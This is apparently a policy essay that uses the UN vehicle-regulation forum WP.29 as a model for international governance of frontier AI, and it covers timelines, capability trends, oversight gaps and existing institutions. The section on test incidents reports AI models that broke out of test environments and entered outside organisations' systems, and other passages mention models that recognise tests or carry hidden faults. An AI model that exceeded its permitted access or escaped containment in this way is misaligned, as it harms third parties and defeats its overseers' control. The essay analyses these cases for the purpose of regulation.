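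Common qualifications for auditors are also feasible. The EU code suggests that people who evaluate models should have a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' experience, but it has no similar list for people who would audit a company's safety management. Governments could write one together and train auditors jointly. They would not need to train many. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, or roughly 7 to 20 for each developer. Those staff would, however, have to understand subjects as different as virology and computer security.

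Governments could not yet agree on a pass mark for catastrophic misuse or an acceptable probability of losing control of a model, because nobody can measure either risk well enough. They also could not safely rely on a fixed set of tests while models can recognise the tests. For these risks, mutual recognition would mean accepting another government's judgement about how much danger is tolerable. More realistically, governments could exchange safety cases and audit findings, and each could decide for itself whether to allow a release.

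## How long the rules took and whether AI can wait that long

UN Regulation No. 185 should enter into force at the end of January 2027, a little over twelve years after WP.29 first took up automated driving. A frontier AI rule that took that long would no longer fit the models it was meant for. But governments spent most of those years working out what to require, and only about two writing the text. How much faster an AI forum could be depends on how much of that earlier work it would have to repeat.

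### From the first discussions to entry into force

The dates in this table come from WP.29's session reports and the UN's treaty notices, because later accounts disagree on some of them.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | WP.29 turns its group on intelligent transport systems to automated driving | Concepts |
| February 2015 | The working party on brakes agrees to set up a group on automated steering | Concepts |
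| June 2018 | WP.29 creates GRVA | Concepts |
| June 2019 | WP.29 adopts a framework document on automated vehicles | Concepts |
| June 2020 | WP.29 adopts a narrower rule, on automated lane keeping | Concepts |
| November 2023 | WP.29 decides to write the automated driving rules by 2026 | Drafting |
| June 2024 | Safety guidelines reach WP.29 for final consideration | Concepts, alongside drafting |
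| January 2026 | GRVA adopts both drafts | Drafting |
| 24 June 2026 | Governments vote | Voting |
| 30 July 2026 | The UN notifies the parties, which have six months to object | Voting |
| End of January 2027 | Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force | Voting |

The experts started by defining the levels of automation, which was the group's most urgent task in 2014, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to revise the Terms of Reference for the Intelligent Transport Systems*. WP.29's chair wanted "flexible and swift actions". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group on Automatically Commanded Steering Function* (2015), the steering group's first timetable was so short that the chair of the brakes working party called it very ambitious and asked for a more realistic one.

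WP.29 reorganised itself much faster than it agreed on safety. In June 2018 it considered three ways of restructuring its working parties and created GRVA at the same session, with immediate effect. The United States complained that WP.29 had decided too quickly and on the basis of an informal document, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. A year later the United States joined China, the EU and Japan in proposing the final changes to the framework document, which set out safety principles and a programme of work (GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019)). The same month WP.29 gave mandates to the two expert groups whose work the drafters later built on. The groups' combined guidelines were ready for WP.29 five years later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Deliverables of the Integration Group* (2024).

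The start of drafting is harder to date. WP.29 made the decision in November 2023, GRVA had a proposal for the drafting group in January 2024, and the group's leaders arranged to meet for the first time in Ottawa that March. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a decade of groundwork and two years of intensive drafting, which fits any of these dates.

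Work on concepts took nine years before the November 2023 decision, and drafting took 26 months after it. The voting stage will have taken another year, made up of about five months between GRVA's approval and the vote, another five weeks before the UN sent out the formal notice, and six months for objections. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the UN notice rules that out for Regulation No. 185.

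Countries that use the GTR also have to write it into national law, and that stage has barely begun. In the United States it could take longer than the drafting did, since earlier GTRs that became American law after the Geneva vote did so two to eleven years later.

The experts needed less than the full nine years to work out the concepts, because the two groups that did most of this work started only in 2019. At the January 2026 meeting, Canada's representative recalled a decade of work, while OICA's said that GRVA had created a basis for certification "in a short time", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

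WP.29 met its deadline. In June 2024 GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, said the rules should be ready by mid-2026, according to The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024). Being able to move unsettled questions into guidance and later amendments helped the drafters meet that date.

### Amending 88 older rules

The new rules alone would have been of limited use, because many older regulations assumed that every vehicle had a driver. OICA raised the problem in March 2022, and WP.29 asked all its working parties to screen their regulations within a year. By June 2026 they had prepared 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

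In November 2025 France's representative, speaking for the expert groups, warned that some amendments might be late and suggested splitting them between the June and November 2026 sessions. WP.29 insisted on June for all of them. In December its working party on passive safety, which covers areas such as seat belts and crash protection, approved 18 amendments at a single meeting (GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025)). WP.29 adopted all 92 amendments in June 2026, although experts are still working on the lamps that would show other road users that a car is driving itself.

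A firm deadline evidently helped, but finding and correcting the places where older rules assumed a human driver took more than four years. Governments would face similar work with any law that assumes a person is doing a task that an AI model now does.

### How long other WP.29 rules took

Two other rules for software in vehicles give a better idea of WP.29's normal pace.

| UN Regulation | Work began | Months to the vote | Months to entry into force |
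|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping (No. 157) | September 2018 | 21 | 28 |
| Cybersecurity (No. 155) | December 2016 | 42 | 49 |
| Automated driving (No. 185) | November 2023 | 31 | 38 (expected) |

The lane-keeping rule was quick partly because it originally covered only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Its starting date in the table is when the steering group proposed new terms of reference that allowed a separate regulation (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2018)). The group had already worked on automated steering for more than three years by then, so the rule took almost six years from the group's creation. In 2022 WP.29 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h, and the treaty record lists eleven notices of amendments between October 2021 and January 2026 (United Nations (2020)). WP.29 can therefore adopt a limited rule and extend it with experience, which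 is a promising method for AI.

The cybersecurity rule took longer, but its drafters had less to build on. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps* contrasts the rule with UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. Those talks began in 1998, did not establish that international law applies there until 2015, and later split into two rival processes. The article, written by someone who represented South Korea in the talks, reports that delegates put more effort into opposing rivals' proposals than into finding common ground. It concludes that governments should update rules for particular industries instead of building one large framework for AI.

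The contrast is fair, but the article understates how long WP.29 took. It dates the first cybersecurity discussions to 2018 and the regulation to two years later. But a task force was already considering draft guidelines in December 2016, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. The EU did not apply the regulation to all new vehicles until July 2024, more than seven years later. The advice also fits a medical device better than a frontier model, which people use in many industries at once.

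### What AI could do after another year

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers calculate the time horizon by recording how long human experts take over each task and estimating how a model's chance of success changes with that time.

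If the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in the year from GRVA's approval of the drafts to the regulation's entry into force (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings). METR estimates that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so a tenfold increase would take them to 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. Over the 28 months that the lane-keeping rule took, the same rate would produce a more than two hundredfold increase.

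The rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing tenfold. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November figure still works out to tenfold a year, so no slowdown had appeared by then. Even at the older rate, time horizons would triple while a finished draft waited to become law.

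The measure has limits. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and its horizon at 80% reliability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in programming and mathematics but cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has since found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. People who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out, but the chart alone cannot support that claim.

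Time horizons also don't measure danger. A model that can work on software for ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as likely to help someone make a pathogen, and may be no more likely to escape its developer's control. The speed of progress matters most for rules and safety cases that depend on what models cannot yet do.

Suppose a developer argues that its models are safe because they cannot carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert 80 hours, or two weeks of work. If the length of the attacks that models can carry out followed METR's trend, it would grow from 27 hours to 80 in less than six months. The argument could stop being true while governments could still object to the rule that relied on it. A duty to report stolen model weights would be just as useful after those six months.

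### Ways to make the rules keep up

Process-based rules go out of date more slowly than fixed tests because they let the developer choose the method. Siddartha Khastgir calls the automated driving rules "technology neutral and use-case agnostic", according to the University of Warwick. A manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible whether its system uses hand-written code or one large neural network. Rules that assume a particular technology have to be amended when the technology changes, as the 92 amendments show.

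But a process-based rule leaves assessors to work out what counts as good evidence for each new technology, so some of the delay moves to them. For example, it is still unresolved how far manufacturers must be able to explain systems that use a single neural network. An AI text would also need some figures, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the rules. Governments should put those in an annex that they can change easily, since a developer may find a way to build an equally capable model with less computing power.

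More frequent meetings would help only a little. WP.29 holds three sessions a year, so an amendment that is ready at a random time waits two months on average for the next one. Doubling the sessions would save about a month. The six-month objection period causes a longer delay, and it applies to amendments as well as new regulations. An AI agreement could allow 60 days for objections to changes in technical annexes and keep six months for new duties. But some governments need to consult their parliaments or ministries, and those with few experts would have the most trouble meeting a short deadline.

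Guidance can change without a treaty vote or an objection period. WP.29 used it well for cybersecurity, endorsing an interpretation document in November 2020, two months before the regulation entered into force, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This time the guidance will probably come after the regulation, because WP.29 does not plan to consider the main document until March 2027 and the experts on data recording expect to revise theirs by June. Guidance also cannot impose a duty that the regulation lacks, so it could explain how to test a new kind of AI model but could not require a developer to test it.

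National governments can act while an international text is still in progress. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a useful way to do this. The agency can exempt vehicles from federal standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. It used to set one list of conditions for an exempted vehicle's whole life, but found this often impractical for driving systems that keep improving. Since June 2025 it has been able to attach to an exemption an "operational authorization" that covers what the system can do now. A company might start with a small, low-speed service and later ask to expand it. NHTSA can change the terms as the technology develops or safety problems appear, without reconsidering the whole exemption.

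A government could treat frontier models similarly. It might first authorise a model for a few vetted customers, then allow wider access after reviewing how they used it, and withdraw a tool if an incident showed it was risky. This would require a regulator with power over AI models, and it would work only while the developer kept control of the weights.

National rules can be tightened or relaxed quickly. In April 2025 NHTSA amended its order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, and the new version took effect less than two months later. NHTSA said the change would focus reports on the crashes most likely to need its attention, but it also meant that companies no longer had to report some other crashes. Treaties change slowly, which delays new safety rules but also makes existing ones harder to relax. If governments act alone for several years, they may become attached to their own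 forms and definitions, which would make it harder to agree on a common text.

### Would AI governance have to start from the beginning?

The timeline supports the argument that learning what to require was the slow part. Drafting went quickly once the expert groups had done most of that work. By early July 2024, a little over three months after the planned meeting in Ottawa, the drafters had initial requirements for safety management, safety assessment and driving performance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

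If AI governance had to repeat the whole process, even a very efficient drafting group would save little time. But part of the delay with cars came from the technology, not from the experts. In 2024 no manufacturer was selling a mass-produced car that could drive without a person ready to take over, according to The Star. GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, said it was normal for the industry to have rules before a product reached the mass market, and gave electric vehicles as an example. Regulators could take their time because self-driving cars weren't ready for the mass market either. Frontier models are already in wide use, so regulators have less time but far more evidence to learn from.

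An AI forum could also borrow a good deal from the vehicle rules, the EU code and California's law, which already include workable requirements to have a safety management system, keep records and report incidents. The EU code took about ten months to draft. It was easier to write than WP.29's rules in that it was voluntary and only had to suit one legal system, but it shows that experts can write down the basic duties quickly.

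Drafters of frontier AI rules could not state how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, or specify a reliable test for whether a model would escape human control. WP.29 does not show how to do this work faster. Its experts had the advantage that driving changes slowly. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in 2026 behaves much like one who did so in 2014, so what the experts learned early on was still useful when they wrote the rule. An AI expert group might spend five years learning to test one kind of model and find that developers had moved on to another. It would have to keep working on concepts for as long as the rules existed.

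Governments can shorten this learning by collecting evidence before they agree on a treaty. Before 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, it heard about them haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. The order let it look for patterns and follow up individual cases. Reports of serious AI incidents would let an expert group on frontier models do the same, and a government that already has the legal power to require them can do so before the group exists.

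## AI risks that a market-access agreement does not reach

WP.29's rules take effect when a manufacturer wants to sell a vehicle. They also cover development, because the manufacturer must show that it managed safety from the earliest designs, but a company that never offered its driving system to anyone could ignore them. This gap hardly matters for cars, since a car that never leaves the factory poses little danger to the public. It matters more for frontier AI, because a model can harm people outside the company before its developer sells it, or if the developer never sells it.

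### Models that entered outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which models had entered the live systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing company had left them connected.

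The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which gave it internet access by design. In July, a test agent from OpenAI had escaped its closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats these cases mainly as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. If that is right, the remedy is fairly well known, but a rule about products on sale would not require anyone to apply it.

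Such a rule could even add to the risk. When developers test how well a model can attack computers, they usually switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter, so that the tests measure the model's ability and not the safeguards. The more of these tests a government requires before release, the more often developers will run a capable model without those safeguards. An AI agreement that requires dangerous tests should therefore also specify how to isolate them.

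It should also say who investigates when a test goes wrong. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to test records and to employees, who could share confidential information. That access is generous, but Anthropic decided whether to grant it and who would investigate.

European law may not cover such tests. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The European Commission has asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

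The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and most of these models were supposed to be in a simulation. However, the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, a duty that would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The exemption is also a poor defence for tests on a model already on the market. Even the broadest reading of the Act would not cover a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

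### Models that developers keep for themselves

Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results, often before anyone outside has access. If a new model makes this research faster, the next model arrives sooner and may be better still at research. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. It can happen without the developer selling anything, and a model with a hidden fault could help build its successor before an outside assessor had seen either.

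A strict approval system could make internal use more attractive. If a government takes three months to approve a model, the developer loses three months of sales but can spend that time using the model to build a better one. WP.29 never had to deal with this problem because a carmaker gains almost nothing from using an unapproved car itself. California's reporting duty on internal use shows that a government can require information about a model nobody is selling, but to do so it needs authority over the company, not just the product.

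### Government programmes and copied weights

A market-access agreement would also not cover a model that a defence ministry trains for its own use, because the ministry is not selling it. EU law already exempts military products in both fields. Type approval is optional for vehicles built for the armed forces, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. The gap is tolerable for vehicles because an army lorry with poor brakes endangers a few people near it, but a military model that is good at breaking into computers could endanger people in any country.

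Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect governments to be especially reluctant to accept limits on their own AI development, because each would fear that others were secretly cheating and that inspectors would expose its secrets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies, partly because this could be more secure and legitimate than leaving the work to large technology firms. If governments adopted this proposal, more frontier AI would be in government hands, and an agreement limited to commercial products would cover less of it.

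A market-access rule also cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and stopping publication would not keep a model's abilities rare for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which many more companies and governments could afford.

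### Why nobody inspects governments over cars

If a government lets a manufacturer sell cars with bad brakes, most of the victims are its own residents, and newspapers and insurers notice the crashes. WP.29 can therefore leave enforcement to its members without sending anyone to check on them.

A limit on AI development would be much harder to leave to trust. A violation would take place inside a data centre, the harm could fall on any country, and the violator would gain an advantage. Suppose two countries agree to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next one. If the wait stopped all progress and one country secretly ignored it, that country's models could handle tasks about 77% longer than its rival's, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months (2^(90/109.6) ≈ 1.77, as 3.6 months is about 109.6 days). The real advantage would be smaller, because other research would continue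 during the wait, but the violator could gain it again with every new model.

Inspectors could detect training more easily than most other AI activity. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. One to three companies dominate many stages of the chip supply chain, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

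Belfield describes one proposal that would let an auditor check for secret training. The auditor would send a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

This approach depends on frontier training remaining large and concentrated. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken it. It is also poorly suited to policing a waiting period, because a finished model uses chips in much the same way whether it is helping to design its successor or answering customers. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the company's records and talk to its staff.

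### Aviation, nuclear, financial and climate bodies as models

Ho and colleagues group proposals for international AI bodies by function, such as setting standards, monitoring compliance or building scientific agreement. This is more useful than asking which existing institution is the best model for AI, because none does everything that governing AI would require.

ICAO's audits of national aviation regulators inspired the idea of certifying whole countries. An AI version could reach further than WP.29 does, because auditors could check whether a country's regulator supervises testing and internal use as well as sales. For these risks, the strongest objection is that the aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, not military, customs or police aircraft. An AI treaty copied from it would leave out government AI programmes.

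The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Belfield proposes an AI agency that would similarly monitor companies and data centres directly. Its powers could grow slowly, as the IAEA's did. The IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Critics say that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, that training depends on very visible equipment, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. His point about equipment is the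 strongest, but it applies only to training. An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what is left, but an inventory would not reveal that a model's weights had been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

The more serious objection is that an AI agency on the IAEA's terms would inspect almost everyone except the United States and China, which do most of the frontier development. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. Getting these two countries to accept more would depend on politics rather than inspection technique. One study in Hatz's review contrasts the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt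 to preserve American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers agreed to the treaty once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, is the model for putting pressure on outsiders. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more wary of doing business with them. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries follow its standards without being full members because they think it serves their interests. An AI body could offer access to advanced chips or models to countries that meet its standards. This might stop small countries from becoming havens for careless developers.

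A market-access agreement would do little to bring in China. The American restrictions on chip sales to China apply whatever Chinese developers do about safety. Easing those restrictions would be the obvious reward for joining, but many Americans who want an agreement would refuse to offer it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". On those terms, safety would be China's only reason to join.

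The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) performs the least intrusive of these functions, establishing what scientists know. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives approve the key documents line by line, but their changes must be consistent with the underlying science. A similar body for AI could help governments agree on how dangerous a given ability is, without inspecting anyone.

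The main objection to copying the climate panel for AI is that the panel summarises a large and mature science. Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, which leaves more room for politics. The method is also slow, as the panel completed its last two full sets of reports more than eight years apart. In that time, frontier AI went from barely writing a sentence to proving theorems. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less formal scientific panels might cope better.

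### One organisation or several

Governments could put these functions into a single organisation or divide them among several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw on the history of other treaties. A single organisation takes less money and staff time to attend, which matters to poorer countries and small campaign groups. It can also prevent conflicting policies. The ozone treaty, for example, encouraged manufacturers to switch to gases that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. An AI body that promoted wide access to models could similarly clash with one that tried to keep dangerous model weights secure.

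But large organisations are slow to set up. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect particular difficulty when a few countries dominate a technology and companies know more about it than governments do, and AI meets both conditions. They also warn that a prominent failure could discredit better proposals later.

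Strict rules also put countries off joining. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. WP.29 handles the same trade-off with two treaties, one with heavier duties than the other. Cihon and colleagues take no firm position for or against a central body, and conclude that a badly designed one could be worse than none.

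For frontier AI, the different functions seem to call for separate bodies because they require different members. A scientific panel gains credibility from including as many countries as possible. Inspections of the largest data centres would have to start with the United States and China, and adding a hundred other governments to that negotiation would probably only delay it.

### The AI bodies that already exist

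The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) surveys the existing international bodies for AI. The network of national AI institutes runs joint tests of frontier models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first Dialogue due in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's yearly report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights, has produced a binding treaty on AI, but the treaty sets no technical requirements for frontier models.

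The table shows which of WP.29's functions these bodies come closest to performing.

| WP.29 function | Closest AI body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts compare tests and evidence | Network of AI institutes | Power to write binding rules; China was not a founding member |
| Experts study a technology before drafting begins | UN scientific panel | A mandate to propose requirements |
| Any UN member can take part | UN Global Dialogue | Power to adopt a technical rule |
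| Governments vote on rules and amend them | None | No body has this power for frontier models |
| Governments accept one another's approvals | None | No agreement covers frontier models |

The network is the most promising place for technical work to begin. Belfield suggests that if its members agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, and each required that method at home, they would create an international standard without a treaty. But only countries in the network would share the method. China's proposed organisation could help extend a common method to other countries. If it and the network each developed their own tests, however, developers would face two sets of requirements, and governments would lose the chance to compare results.

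### Proposals to slow development

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies publicly asked for a way to control the speed of AI development in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that they worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement later reached 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

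The statement asked for the ability to slow AI development without calling for a slowdown, which probably helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about whether one is necessary. It also identified the right gap, since nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that a rival has slowed down.

Amodei went further in September 2026, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators (outsiders with much the same access as employees), that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. In November he outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build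 powerful AI first.

Risk assessments and tests can be tied to a product's release, as they are for cars. The embedded evaluators and the speed limit target what happens inside the company. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Amodei would have the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. An embedded evaluator who works alongside the staff could see whether they have started to use the model, which a vehicle auditor who visits occasionally would probably miss.

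Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on new capabilities, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could grow. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors may not follow because a delay that long is a real setback.

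There is reason to be wary of a developer that proposes rules for its own industry. Anthropic would help decide what counts as a model that "advances the frontier", and a law that only rich companies could comply with would protect its position. Its conduct is also open to question. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

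Support shrank as the proposals became more specific. Major developers backed the general call in September, although policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. A company can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, but a legally required waiting period would delay its work.

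Even if Congress passed the whole plan, it would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. An embedded evaluator could assure the US government that a developer was keeping to the waiting period, but China's government would have no reason to trust an evaluator chosen by Americans. Neither country is likely to admit the other's evaluators. Amodei's essay welcomes a more modest step that the White House took in September 2026, towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other that a model had escaped from a test, which no vehicle-style approval would have caught, but the hotline would not show whether either country had slowed down.
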